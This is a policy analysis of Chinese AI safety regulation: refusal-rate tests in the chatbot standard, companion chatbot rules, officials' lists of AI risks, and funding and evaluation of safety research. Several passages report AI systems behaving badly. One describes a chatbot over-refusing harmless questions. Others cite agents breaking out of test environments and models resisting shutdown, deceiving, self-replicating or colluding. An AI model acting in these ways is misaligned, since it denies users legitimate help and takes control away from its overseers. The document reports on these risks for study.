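The start-up failed because its model refused too many questions. Companies have a strong reason to build models that do this, since they are responsible for every sentence their chatbots produce. Without a limit on refusals, the easiest way to satisfy the regulator would be to build a chatbot that declined to discuss anything related to politics, religion or illness.

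Under the main text of the standard, companies are to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. An appendix turns this into two tests. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in one bank and at most 5 per cent of those in another, with at least 500 questions in each. A model that refuses everything or answers everything will fail one of the tests, so to pass both it has to tell similar questions apart.

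The harmless questions are about topics on which a nervous company would refuse most. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. In the imagined case, the engineers had trained the model on so many refusals about separatism that it would not describe a Tibetan festival or name the rivers of Xinjiang. They added examples of ordinary questions about both regions with good answers. The model then refused 12 harmless questions instead of 36, but it also answered six more that it should have refused and gave more risky answers overall. With this trade-off between safety and usefulness, the start-up could pass only because it had some margin on the other tests.

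Chinese officials rarely say how much weight "equal emphasis on development and security" gives to each side. These rules set a numerical limit for each, and the two limits happen to be equal. A company may answer up to 5 per cent of the questions it should refuse and refuse up to 5 per cent of those it should answer. Including a minimum for usefulness in a safety test is sensible, and regulators elsewhere could copy it, whatever they think of the list of forbidden subjects.

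The limit requires chatbots to discuss certain subjects, but it doesn't protect opinions about them. A chatbot has to answer a question about how China's legislature works, but the answer must still contain none of the 31 risks, so it can't harm the national image. A student who asks about the country's history will get a reply, though it may not be complete. This may serve the Party better than silence, because the chatbot can explain the political system in acceptable terms.

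As an exception, a company that builds a specialised model may leave subjects outside the model's field out of the harmless bank, but it must then add them to the bank of questions to refuse. A medical chatbot might therefore have to decline a question about the legislature that a general chatbot must answer.

The limit is also less firm than it looks. It appears only in the appendix, which the drafters marked "for reference", while the 90 per cent pass mark is in the main text. The sample of 300 questions is also small enough that a model that really refuses 7 per cent of harmless questions would pass about one time in ten by chance, and the test method doesn't stop a company from drawing another sample after a bad result.

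### Companion chatbots

In April 2026 the CAC and four other government bodies issued measures for chatbots that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They took effect on 15 July. Customer service, work assistants, teaching and research are exempt unless they involve such a relationship. The new measures add to the 2023 rules instead of replacing them, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Latham & Watkins.

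The list of banned conduct again begins with threats to the state. Under the full text, which the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese, companion chatbots may not endanger national security, incite subversion, violate core socialist values or spread "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that deny its achievements or heroes. The next item forbids them to encourage suicide or self-harm. Others ban flattery that makes users dependent and damages their real relationships, and manipulation that leads them into unreasonable decisions. One item bans coaxing users into revealing either state secrets or private information.

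Companies may not design chatbots with the goal of replacing human company, controlling users' minds or causing addiction. A chatbot must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user wants to leave, it must stop promptly rather than prolong the conversation. If a user shows clear signs of being suicidal, the company must step in and contact a guardian or an emergency contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion.

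These rules would help users, including lonely teenagers, under any government and whatever its motive. They also serve social stability, because a suicide after months of talking with a chatbot can cause public anger. Sacks notes that Chinese rules often follow domestic incidents, when the Party has to show that it responds to public demands to keep its authority.

The rules also reduce users' privacy. To intervene in a crisis, a company must monitor users for extreme emotions and know whom to call, so users have to give their age and the name of a guardian or emergency contact. A system that recognises despair in private messages could be retrained to recognise anger at the government. The measures restrict how companies may share conversations or train on them, but allow exceptions provided for by law.

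ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features of their chatbots Doubao and Qianwen on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent had removed Yuanbao's on 30 June, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Doubao's users had three months to move their data to Maoxiang, a sister app. Other companion apps reported many new users and began to ask for identity documents. Some users therefore moved their attachments from general chatbots to specialised ones, which are covered by the new protections but have a wholly emotional purpose.

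Fines probably did not cause this retreat. Where no other law sets a penalty, the fine in serious cases is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health is harmed. These amounts are trivial for Alibaba. Authorities can also order a company to stop the service, and a large company probably has more to lose from a scandal over a companion feature than it can earn from the feature. When Sacks visited China that summer, many technology companies were worried about complying, and some had removed their AI agents from the app stores.

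As usual, the measures also encourage development. Providers may expand into care for children and company for the elderly, and the CAC will promote sandboxes for them. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes Chen Liang, a law school dean, who expects the rules to turn companies away from maximising engagement and towards applications with real social value. That would be a good result, but there is little evidence so far. Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October, the CAC identified one as a companion.

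### Whose safety the rules protect

Many of these requirements would reduce harm under any government. They include consent for personal data, checks for back doors, protection of minors, limits on emotional manipulation, and tests for discrimination and for answers that endanger someone's health.

Other rules mainly protect the Party, since a chatbot that accurately reports criticism of Party rule harms no user. The bans on inciting people to overturn the socialist system, harming the national image and spreading historical nihilism belong to political security, which the state security ministry treats as a front line in its account of AI. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), in a note on an earlier draft about training data, describes a definition of safety that includes physical safety and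 the prevention of disinformation, but also censorship of criticism of Party rule.

Some entries could belong to either kind, depending on who applies them. The ban on "false and harmful information" covers a fake cancer cure, but an official could also use it against an early report of an epidemic. Most governments forbid incitement to terrorism, but many disagree about who is a terrorist.

The test looks less political than its reputation suggests when judged by the number of questions required for each risk. Three of the 31 risks are clearly about protecting the state or the Party: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or threats to stability. These risks account for 150 of the 1,130 required questions, or about 13 per cent. Including false information and other prohibited content brings the share to about 22 per cent. Questions about discrimination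 make up 40 per cent.

The thresholds put more weight on political content than the counts do. The stricter test, which requires a 95 per cent refusal rate, and the keyword list have to cover only core socialist values and discrimination. Suicide and medical harm belong to other groups, where a company has to meet only the 90 per cent average. Enforcement could add to this emphasis on politics, because a regulator who finds one subversive answer in a thousand is unlikely to be satisfied, whatever the standard allows.

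Developers use the same techniques to block dangerous content and political content. To make a model refuse requests for bomb recipes, engineers collect dangerous requests, have people label them, train the model to decline them and test it on new wordings. They follow the same steps, with different examples and labels, to make it refuse to write calls for a protest. Data filters, output classifiers and question banks work this way too. A company that can keep its model from praising separatism therefore has most of the tools it needs to keep it from encouraging suicide, and vice versa.

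## The Ministry of State Security's account of AI risk

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out his ministry's view of AI in a signed essay of 13 September 2026. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay appeared in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. China created the ministry in 1983 by merging the police ministry's counter-intelligence department with a Party intelligence department. According to an essay in the China Leadership Monitor, one motive for the merger was fear of foreign infiltration while the country was opening up.

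Chen discusses the benefits of AI before its dangers. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI a strategic industry and asks officials to treat innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement". He also asks them to consider the well-being of all humanity.

### Six risks and who causes them

Chen's first risk is to political security. According to Jinrongjie, which printed the six risks in Chinese, he begins by saying that by June more than 500 million people in China used AI products, and models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of words they read and write) a day. He writes that "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives use deepfakes, generated text and automated commenters to mass-produce political rumours and stir up antagonism. The adoption figures are an odd introduction to this risk, since a forged video can deceive people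 who have never used a chatbot.

In this case people cause the harm, using AI that does what they ask. China's content rules are a weak defence against them, because a foreign agency can write its rumours with a model that no Chinese regulator has seen. This worry also predates today's models. Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* reports that Chen had warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare" in an earlier article for the same magazine.

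The second risk is cyberattack. Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI is making it much faster to find software flaws and write malware. He writes that some countries and organisations can now find flaws in bulk, link them automatically into a route through a network and complete complex break-ins. Attackers need less skill and money than before. As with the first risk, he attributes the harm to hostile states and groups.

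Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, had given a similar warning in June. By mid-September, reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but attacks had not risen in proportion.

Martin also notes that Chen did not discuss China's own use of AI in cyberattacks. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude, an American model, to hunt for flaws. The group had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

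Chen's third risk, espionage and leaks, has several causes. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information, and to build profiles of people. Careless users in China send sensitive material abroad by pasting it into foreign AI products. Chen also blames open-source agents such as OpenClaw, nicknamed the "lobster" in China, which have structural faults that can expose users' information or let outsiders control their devices. It usually takes an attacker to exploit these faults.

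The fourth risk is foreign technological monopoly, caused by governments and companies abroad. Chen accuses certain countries of using blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed-source products to hold others back in the name of national security. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that a year earlier, in the same magazine, he called foreign suppression of China's cyber technology industry the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity. This harm can occur without any AI system malfunctioning. The complaint about closed products is in some tension with the warning about OpenClaw, which is dangerous partly because anyone can download it and give it wide permissions.

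The fifth risk, to social governance, is the only one in which the AI system itself is a main cause. Opaque algorithms may amplify existing prejudice, and it is hard to establish who is responsible for automated decisions. People also contribute by feeding a model "poisoned" data or misusing personal information. Chen adds that laws and ethical rules often lag behind the technology, which is a failing of governments.

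The sixth risk is a change in the nature of war. Chen writes that whoever has the algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative. His example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI helped to combine intelligence, identify targets and support decisions. The danger he describes comes from rival armed forces whose AI works well. His description of this risk does not include AI errors, such as a targeting system picking the wrong building. His reasoning gives China a motive to develop military AI faster.

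Foreign adversaries are therefore a main cause of five of the six risks. The list resembles the one Chen gave for general threats to China in an April essay for *Qiushi*. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the six threats in that essay as foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the great-power contest over technology. The September list repeats subversion, espionage and the technology contest, with AI added.

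Chen does not include loss of control among his six headings, and none of the harms he describes under them involves an AI that resists human commands. He therefore did not rank loss of control among the main threats. But the list is only part of a long essay, which also covers eight points of guidance from Xi and a set of remedies, so the list alone is not enough to conclude that he ignores or dismisses the risk.

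### What Chen proposes

Chen wants closer coordination between government departments and stronger security reviews, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He proposes a platform for supervising AI security, to monitor risks and give early warning. He asks for more research into AI's basic principles, its development trends and key technologies such as chips and software. He wants faster progress on laws on AI research, development, use and oversight. Internationally, he calls for open rules and shared technology, and opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers".

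The monitoring platform is best suited to the first three risks. It might detect a thousand new accounts posting the same forged video, or an automated attack that tries one power company after another. Its value to the public would depend on who ran it and what data it collected, since a system that scans for political rumours could also record who spreads them.

Domestic chips would reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers, but they would not address bias or careless use. Research into AI's basic principles could help explain opaque models, but it could equally be used to make models more powerful.

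The proposed law could matter most for safety because Chen wants it to cover research. Unlike the 2023 rules on generative AI, it could apply to a dangerous model before release, even if the ministry mainly wanted to stop secrets from leaking from labs.

### The CAC's five risks

Twelve days before Chen's essay appeared, the CAC gave its own list of AI risks at a press conference for the national cybersecurity week. Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, named five: weaknesses inherent in the technology, leaps in what models can do, the rapid spread of agents, misuse, and foreign "technological hegemony". Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports the list in full.

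Many of the same subjects appear in both lists, but in different places.

| Subject | Wang, 1 September | Chen, 13 September |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque or biased models | First, as a flaw in the technology | Fifth, as a problem for social governance |
| Models that find software flaws | Second, because they undermine existing defences | Second, as a weapon for attackers |
| Loss of control | Second, as an "extreme" risk | No heading |
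| OpenClaw and similar agents | Third, as a risk of their own | Third, as a source of leaks |
| Harmful information | Fourth, with other misuse | First, as an attack on political security |
| Dangerous biology; lost jobs | Fourth | No heading |
| Export controls | Fifth | Fourth |
| War | No heading | Sixth |

Wang begins with faults that AI would have even if China had no enemies. Engineers cannot easily trace an error in a model's reasoning, and a tiny change to the input may produce a wrong answer. Wang objects partly on economic grounds, because these faults keep AI out of complex settings that tolerate few errors. A hospital or a railway, for example, would have good reason to delay adopting it.

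Both officials worry about capable models finding software flaws, but Wang connects this to loss of control, citing recent incidents in which agents under test broke out into real systems. The attackers Chen describes choose their targets, whereas in these incidents an agent did something its developers had not wanted. A counterintelligence ministry can do little about that, while a regulator can order the developer to improve its tests.

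In Wang's view, agents change the kind of harm AI can do, from producing bad content to taking action. Wang warns that an attacker who takes over an agent like OpenClaw turns a capable assistant into an undercover accomplice. The CAC and the state security ministry agree about this danger, but the CAC can deal with the product, while the ministry can deal with the spy who exploits it.

The simplest explanation for the different lists is that each body described the problems it is responsible for. The CAC supervises companies, so it needs to know which faults they should fix. The ministry looks for hostile intent and finds it behind most AI risks. This gives the two bodies different interests when they compete for staff, money or a part in the coming AI law. More model testing would strengthen the CAC, while more security reviews and monitoring might extend the ministry's role further into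 the CAC's area of responsibility.

There is little sign of an open dispute, however, and the differences between the two lists suggest a division of labour more than a disagreement over policy. The lists overlap considerably, and the CAC published Chen's essay in its own magazine, where he has written before. A press conference on cybersecurity would also cover different material from a minister's essay on national security.

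The CAC can also sound like the state security ministry. In discussing technological hegemony, Wang accuses certain countries of spreading their values through training data and of publishing untrue test reports to smear other countries' models. Wang gives no example of such a report. The accusation could seriously damage cooperation on safety, because an official who dislikes a foreign lab's finding about a Chinese model can now call it a smear instead of checking it.

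### Does Chinese AI safety protect only the Party?

Sacks wrote in the *Financial Times* column that Western commentators often claim American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party. Sacks objected that these commentators use the contrast as an excuse to block new safeguards in the United States.

*Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS on the national security risks of Chinese AI, takes the related view that the Party treats advanced AI systems as instruments of "political control, economic dominance, and great-power competition". Although this claim is about the systems rather than the safety rules, anyone who accepts it will probably expect the rules to serve the same ends.

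The critics can point to Chen's essay, which puts political security first, and to the official review of chatbots, which mainly checks political content. Their view is also consistent with many of the rules that help ordinary people, such as those on companion chatbots, because a Party that cared only about staying in power would still want to prevent public anger.

Sacks cites Chen's warning about "cognitive warfare" and accepts that Party control and censorship are central to Chinese regulation. But she argues that officials also have other aims, and she gives several kinds of evidence.

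Taxi drivers in Wuhan protested after Baidu put a fleet of driverless taxis on the city's streets, because they feared for their livelihoods, and the protests drew the leadership's attention. Courts around the country have ruled for people who sued after losing their jobs to AI. The protests fit the critics' account fairly well, since the Party fears unrest. But workers who win in court benefit whatever the Party's motive, and a government concerned only with order could have dispersed the drivers and given the dismissed workers no help.

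Sacks also cites the Supreme People's Court, which in September accepted that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property. Sacks appears to mean the opinions that Zou discusses, which guide judges and did not make any particular company pay. Sacks adds that academics with government ties have proposed making AI providers prove that they are not responsible for a harm. This would help a passenger injured in a driverless car, who cannot inspect its software. But it remains a proposal, so it shows only what officials may be willing to consider.

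The evidence on advanced AI is harder for the critics to explain. Sacks points to two documents. A September report on frontier AI risk, linked to the CAC, covers a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. TC260's new framework, released the day after Chen's essay, deals with agents that resist being switched off. Neither document was a response to public pressure of the kind seen in Wuhan. A critic can answer that the Party fears AI it cannot control, but its interest in avoiding that danger is much the same as everyone else's.

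Official declarations are weaker evidence of the government's motives. Xinhua's commentary on Xi's Shanghai speech describes China as preventing runaway AI from turning against human well-being, but a government that cared only about itself would also have good reason to publish that.

The critics' reading explains well the order of Chen's risks and why chatbot filing depends on a service's influence over public opinion. But its strict form, in which only threats to Party rule count, leaves much of Wang's list unexplained. For example, a factory's AI model failing after a small change to its input does not endanger the Party. Critics can reply that better factories make the Party more popular, but then almost any useful rule would count as regime protection, and no evidence could count against their reading. The same reasoning would treat a car safety rule passed before an election as only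 an elected government's attempt to protect itself.

Sacks's reading explains why one government regulates subversion, suicide and driverless taxis, but the examples Sacks gives do not show which aim prevails when two conflict. If an engineer at a Chinese lab published evidence that the lab's newest model had resisted being switched off, Wang's concern about loss of control would be a reason to welcome the warning and investigate, while Chen's concerns about rumours and leaks would be reasons to remove it and investigate the engineer.

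They also mostly concern what companies do to the public. None of them limits how the police, or Chen's own ministry, may use AI.

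## Which safety research the policy encourages

In September 2026 Chen asked for more research into AI's basic principles, and an expert at the CAC's data and technology centre said China urgently needs better safety tests. Official requests don't always lead to research, so officials' documents alone are a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories will study.

A government can encourage a field of research by naming it in a document, by setting a requirement that companies need the research to meet, or by funding it. Naming a field is the weakest evidence of encouragement because it takes no money or effort, though universities can learn from it which proposals will be welcome. A requirement gives companies a reason to do the research, but only until they meet it. Funding is strong evidence when officials set it aside for the field, and much weaker when it pays the salary of a professor who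 happens to choose that field.

The table grades nine fields in this way. Robustness is a model's ability to work properly when its input is unusual or hostile. Interpretability research is the study of how a model arrives at its output. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Oversight research is the study of how people can supervise an AI system that understands its work better than they do.

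| Field | Do officials name it? | Must companies do it? | Known public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filtering | Yes, in most AI rules | Yes, before public release | Industry ministry's benchmark |
| Robustness | Yes | Partly, through questions meant to provoke bad answers | Industry ministry's benchmark |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | Yes | Loosely, except in sensitive services | Industry ministry's benchmark |
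| Interpretability | Yes, repeatedly | No test | General research funding only |
| Watermarking and traceability | Yes | Yes for labels, no for robust watermarks | General research funding only |
| Security testing | Yes | Yes, before public release | State institutes' tests |
| Control of agents | Yes, at length since 2026 | Not yet; guidelines and planned standards | Work on standards |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Yes | No | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
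| Oversight of more capable systems | The danger, but hardly the research | No | A Beijing key laboratory |

Chinese officials name almost every field of safety research, so being named hardly distinguishes one field from another. Geopolitechs lists explainability, watermarking, kill switches and adversarial training among the technical measures in version 2.0 of TC260's framework. In adversarial training, engineers attack a model with misleading input and train it to withstand the attack. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 also calls for more investment in research on interpretability, transparency and safety, according to the *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. Concordia AI adds that it is unclear how China will carry out the plan.

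Oversight research is an exception to the policy's encouragement of safety research. Officials name loss of control as a danger, but their remedies are monitoring, circuit breakers and emergency plans. These all rely on people recognising bad behaviour when they see it, which oversight researchers cannot take for granted.

### What companies have to be able to do

Requirements differ much more sharply between fields. To get a public chatbot past the regulator, every developer needs people who can work on content filters and refusals. Since September 2025, companies have also had to put a visible label on generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label is easy to remove. A watermark built into the image or text itself might survive copying and editing, but it is a harder research problem, and the rules only encourage it.

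The 2023 measures also call for steps towards accuracy and transparency. Wrong answers count against a model mainly in sensitive services such as medicine, and no test requires a company to explain why its model gave a particular answer. A developer can probably meet the transparency duty by describing the service clearly, without doing any interpretability research.

Requirements for AI agents may follow fairly soon. In 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on agent safety that describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260's priorities for the year also include agent safety and guardrails.

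No Chinese rule yet requires companies to test for catastrophic capabilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) judges that the current rules mainly address harm from content and security failures. Yet the government's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents next to earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260 then issued emergency guidelines for generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that they mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly. A company that follows the guidelines will get better at monitoring its chatbot's inputs and outputs, but it won't necessarily learn whether the model could copy itself to another computer.

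In July 2026 a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a standard set of AI safety tests, as Richard Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). The tests will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated tools will feed models large amounts of unusual or hostile input under human supervision. The aims include fewer hallucinations and data leaks, and better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

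The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the chatbot standard. The centre has probably adopted the standard's list. If so, the new tests will measure familiar risks more rigorously but won't check whether models deceive their testers or resist being switched off. "Value alignment" would then mean, at least in part, agreement with the core socialist values. Western researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

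State institutes test AI models for cyberattack capability more readily than for other dangerous capabilities, since it is also part of ordinary cybersecurity. In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, reported on tests of fifteen models that write code. Zhang and colleagues write that it rated two as high-risk, and that one of its concerns was how often a model could give an amateur complete code for an attack. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against such misuse. CAICT ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has since invited companies to register for its 2026 tests, so those that expect to do badly can presumably choose not to take part.

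Official opinion has moved since then. The September 2026 report on frontier risks, which Sacks links to the CAC, covers attacks on energy, transport and health care as well as catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. It calls for evaluations before deployment, and for monitoring and verification. Sacks says a reader could at first glance mistake it for an American or European memo. The report is the most direct official request so far for dangerous-capability evaluations, but labs are not required to comply.

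### Public money for safety research

Most Chinese safety researchers are already publicly funded in a broad sense. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that 20 of the 28 key research groups in Concordia AI's July 2026 survey are at universities. Chinese universities are mostly public, so the state pays many of the salaries. This shows that the state tolerates the research and hosts it in public institutions, but not that anyone in government chose the subject.

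A few signs suggest that officials deliberately choose which safety research to encourage. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed non-profit institute, runs a large programme of risk evaluations. In Beijing, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for evaluating the risks of advanced AI. One of the institutions behind it is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which works on keeping very capable AI in line with human aims. Its municipal title is a form of official approval, but does not indicate its budget. The senior researcher, Zeng Yi, told *People's Daily* that it is better to slow down slightly.

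Dedicated grants are harder to find. Around the start of 2024, Sixth Tone reported Concordia AI's view that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, including through the National Natural Science Foundation, the main public source of grants for basic research. Officials had just announced a grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI, but it was too early to tell whether larger investments would follow.

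The foundation's March 2026 call offers fairly modest grants for using AI in scientific discovery, including generative AI for fusion energy and biomanufacturing, according to the University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026). Other calls may fund safety research, but this one fits the pattern of the economic plans, in which AI for science has a named programme while the industry ministry promised alignment research without specifying an amount of funding.

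Private money does little to fill the gap. EconoTimes cites an October essay in which Nick Corvino described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". To fund work in China, foreign charities must register an office there or send the money through a Chinese partner's bank account. About 14.6 billion yuan, roughly a tenth of Chinese donations in 2023, went to scientific research, but nobody has published the share for AI safety.

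These rules on charities may influence safety research as much as any policy document on AI. A researcher without independent funding has to work for a university, a state laboratory or a company. Universities and state laboratories depend on official approval, and a company will want results it can use.

### The $8.2 billion fund

China has an $8.2 billion fund for investing in the AI industry. In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, the American technology executive Judd Rosenblatt mistakenly wrote that China had set up a fund of that size for AI control research, which would be much larger than the figures above.

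The fund is a limited partnership with 60.06 billion yuan, or about $8.2 billion. Its registered business is private equity investment, investment management and asset management, according to Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025). It therefore buys shares in companies to profit from their growth, rather than giving research grants to laboratories.

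Nearly all the money came from the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund. On the business site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) reported that this phase had 344 billion yuan from the finance ministry, six large state banks and others, and put in 60 billion as the only limited partner, so about a sixth of the money raised for chips went into AI. The remaining 60 million yuan presumably came from the partnership's managers.

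Reports largely agree on what the fund invests in. According to Ma and Tan's *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (2025), the industry and finance ministries set it up to speed up investment in AI infrastructure and cutting-edge technologies. The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) describes equity investments in support of the state's AI strategy. Particle.news' *China Launches $8.2 Billion AI Fund to Boost Early-Stage Innovation* gives the most specific list, which consists of computing power, data, algorithms, applications and embodied AI (robots and other machines with bodies) and does not include safety.

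The fund's dealings also suggest this. By June 2026 it was reportedly completing talks to join DeepSeek's first round of outside funding, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026). The Asset's *China US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* compares the fund's strategy with that of Alibaba, which has bought stakes in most of China's leading AI labs, partly to build its own ecosystem.

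The mistake may have come from the word *kekong*, "controllable", which Chinese writers also use to mean independence from foreign suppliers. The fund is meant to make China more self-sufficient in technology, but an American reader who saw "controllable AI" in translation could easily think it meant AI that humans can control.

Some of the money may still pay for safety work. If the fund invests in DeepSeek, it will own part of a company that has tested its models for dangerous behaviour. But DeepSeek would decide how much to spend on safety, and the investors would mainly want a return. The fund is good evidence that Beijing will spend heavily on AI, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Beijing will support control research.

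### What Chinese researchers study

The best counts of Chinese safety papers come from Concordia AI. Its surveys count technical papers relevant to the safety of the most advanced AI and identify the groups that write a substantial share of them. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI (2024) found nearly 15 such papers a month over the previous six months and named 11 key groups. The monthly count was about 36 by June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to an EconoTimes report on the latest survey.

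| | Spring 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a month | Nearly 15, averaged over six months | About 36 in June 2025; 57 in April 2026 |
| Key research groups | 11 | 28 |

The count has almost quadrupled in two years, a rise too large to dismiss. It is weaker evidence of a change in priorities, because Chinese AI research as a whole was also growing, and safety's share of it may have changed much less. Counts for single months are also unreliable, since researchers hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines. The increase in the number of key groups is probably the better sign, because a group has to keep publishing to count as one. Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to about a tenth of the papers, so the field does not depend on one institution.

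Concordia AI also works in the field whose papers it counts. Its mission is to make advanced AI safer, and it has written safety frameworks with Shanghai AI Laboratory and with the company Z.AI. It has an interest in showing that Chinese safety research is growing, and it decides which papers are relevant. The count may still be accurate, but an independent count would be useful.

The subjects of research have changed too. In 2024 Concordia AI saw growing work on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and on "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but still limited work on interpretability. Its newsletters have since featured papers on supervising systems stronger than humans (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025)), on deception by AI (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*), and on agents that copy themselves. The papers featured in 2026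 include work on agent security and on mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's behaviour to particular parts of its internal computation.

Much of this work is in fields where companies face no requirements. This is partly because Concordia AI surveyed frontier safety, which probably excludes most papers on filtering political content. The survey therefore cannot show whether the rules have led to a large increase in filtering research, though it can show that research on deception and self-copying has grown without such rules.

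### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. It goes further than TC260's framework on what a lab should do with a dangerous model. When a model approaches a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, the developer should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and the developer may have to withhold a model that crosses it from release or stop developing it.

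A model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. To assess how close a model is to that line, testers can use WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which tests skill in laboratory research. Developers should also predict a model's abilities before they build it, based on how performance regularly improves with more computing power and data, and keep monitoring the model after release.

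TC260's grading could rate a very capable in-house model too low. The Shanghai framework would cover such a model, because it says the lab should test the model's capabilities even if no customer ever sees it.

Shanghai AI Lab (2025) then tested recent models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, considering where a model would run, who or what might cause harm, and which ability would make the harm possible. For instance, a cyberattack on a power company might need a model that can write attack code, criminals who want to use it, and a service that does not check its users. The tests covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

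No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and deception, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were in the yellow zone. This was the most concerning result, because models that reason better may also be better at misleading people.

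In February 2026 the laboratory updated five of the areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). It used harder cyberattack scenarios, tested whether one model can persuade another, and studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent's behaviour gets worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. The researchers also tried remedies, which makes the update more useful to a developer than a list of scores.

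The reassuring results of 2025 are now out of date. Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring platform that tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. It initially covered models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

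A Shanghai lab with ties to Fudan University has since tested five leading open-weight models. It found that the basic components of losing human control are already present and measurable, Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

### The companies and the Association

For a long time Chinese companies published very little of this kind. The research firm SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published at or before launch. The companies may have tested more than they published. DeepSeek reportedly checked its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but kept the results private, Zhang and colleagues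 write.

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, promised through a state-backed industry alliance to assess their models before release and test them throughout their use. They did not promise to publish the results, and evidence from SemiAnalysis suggests that few did.

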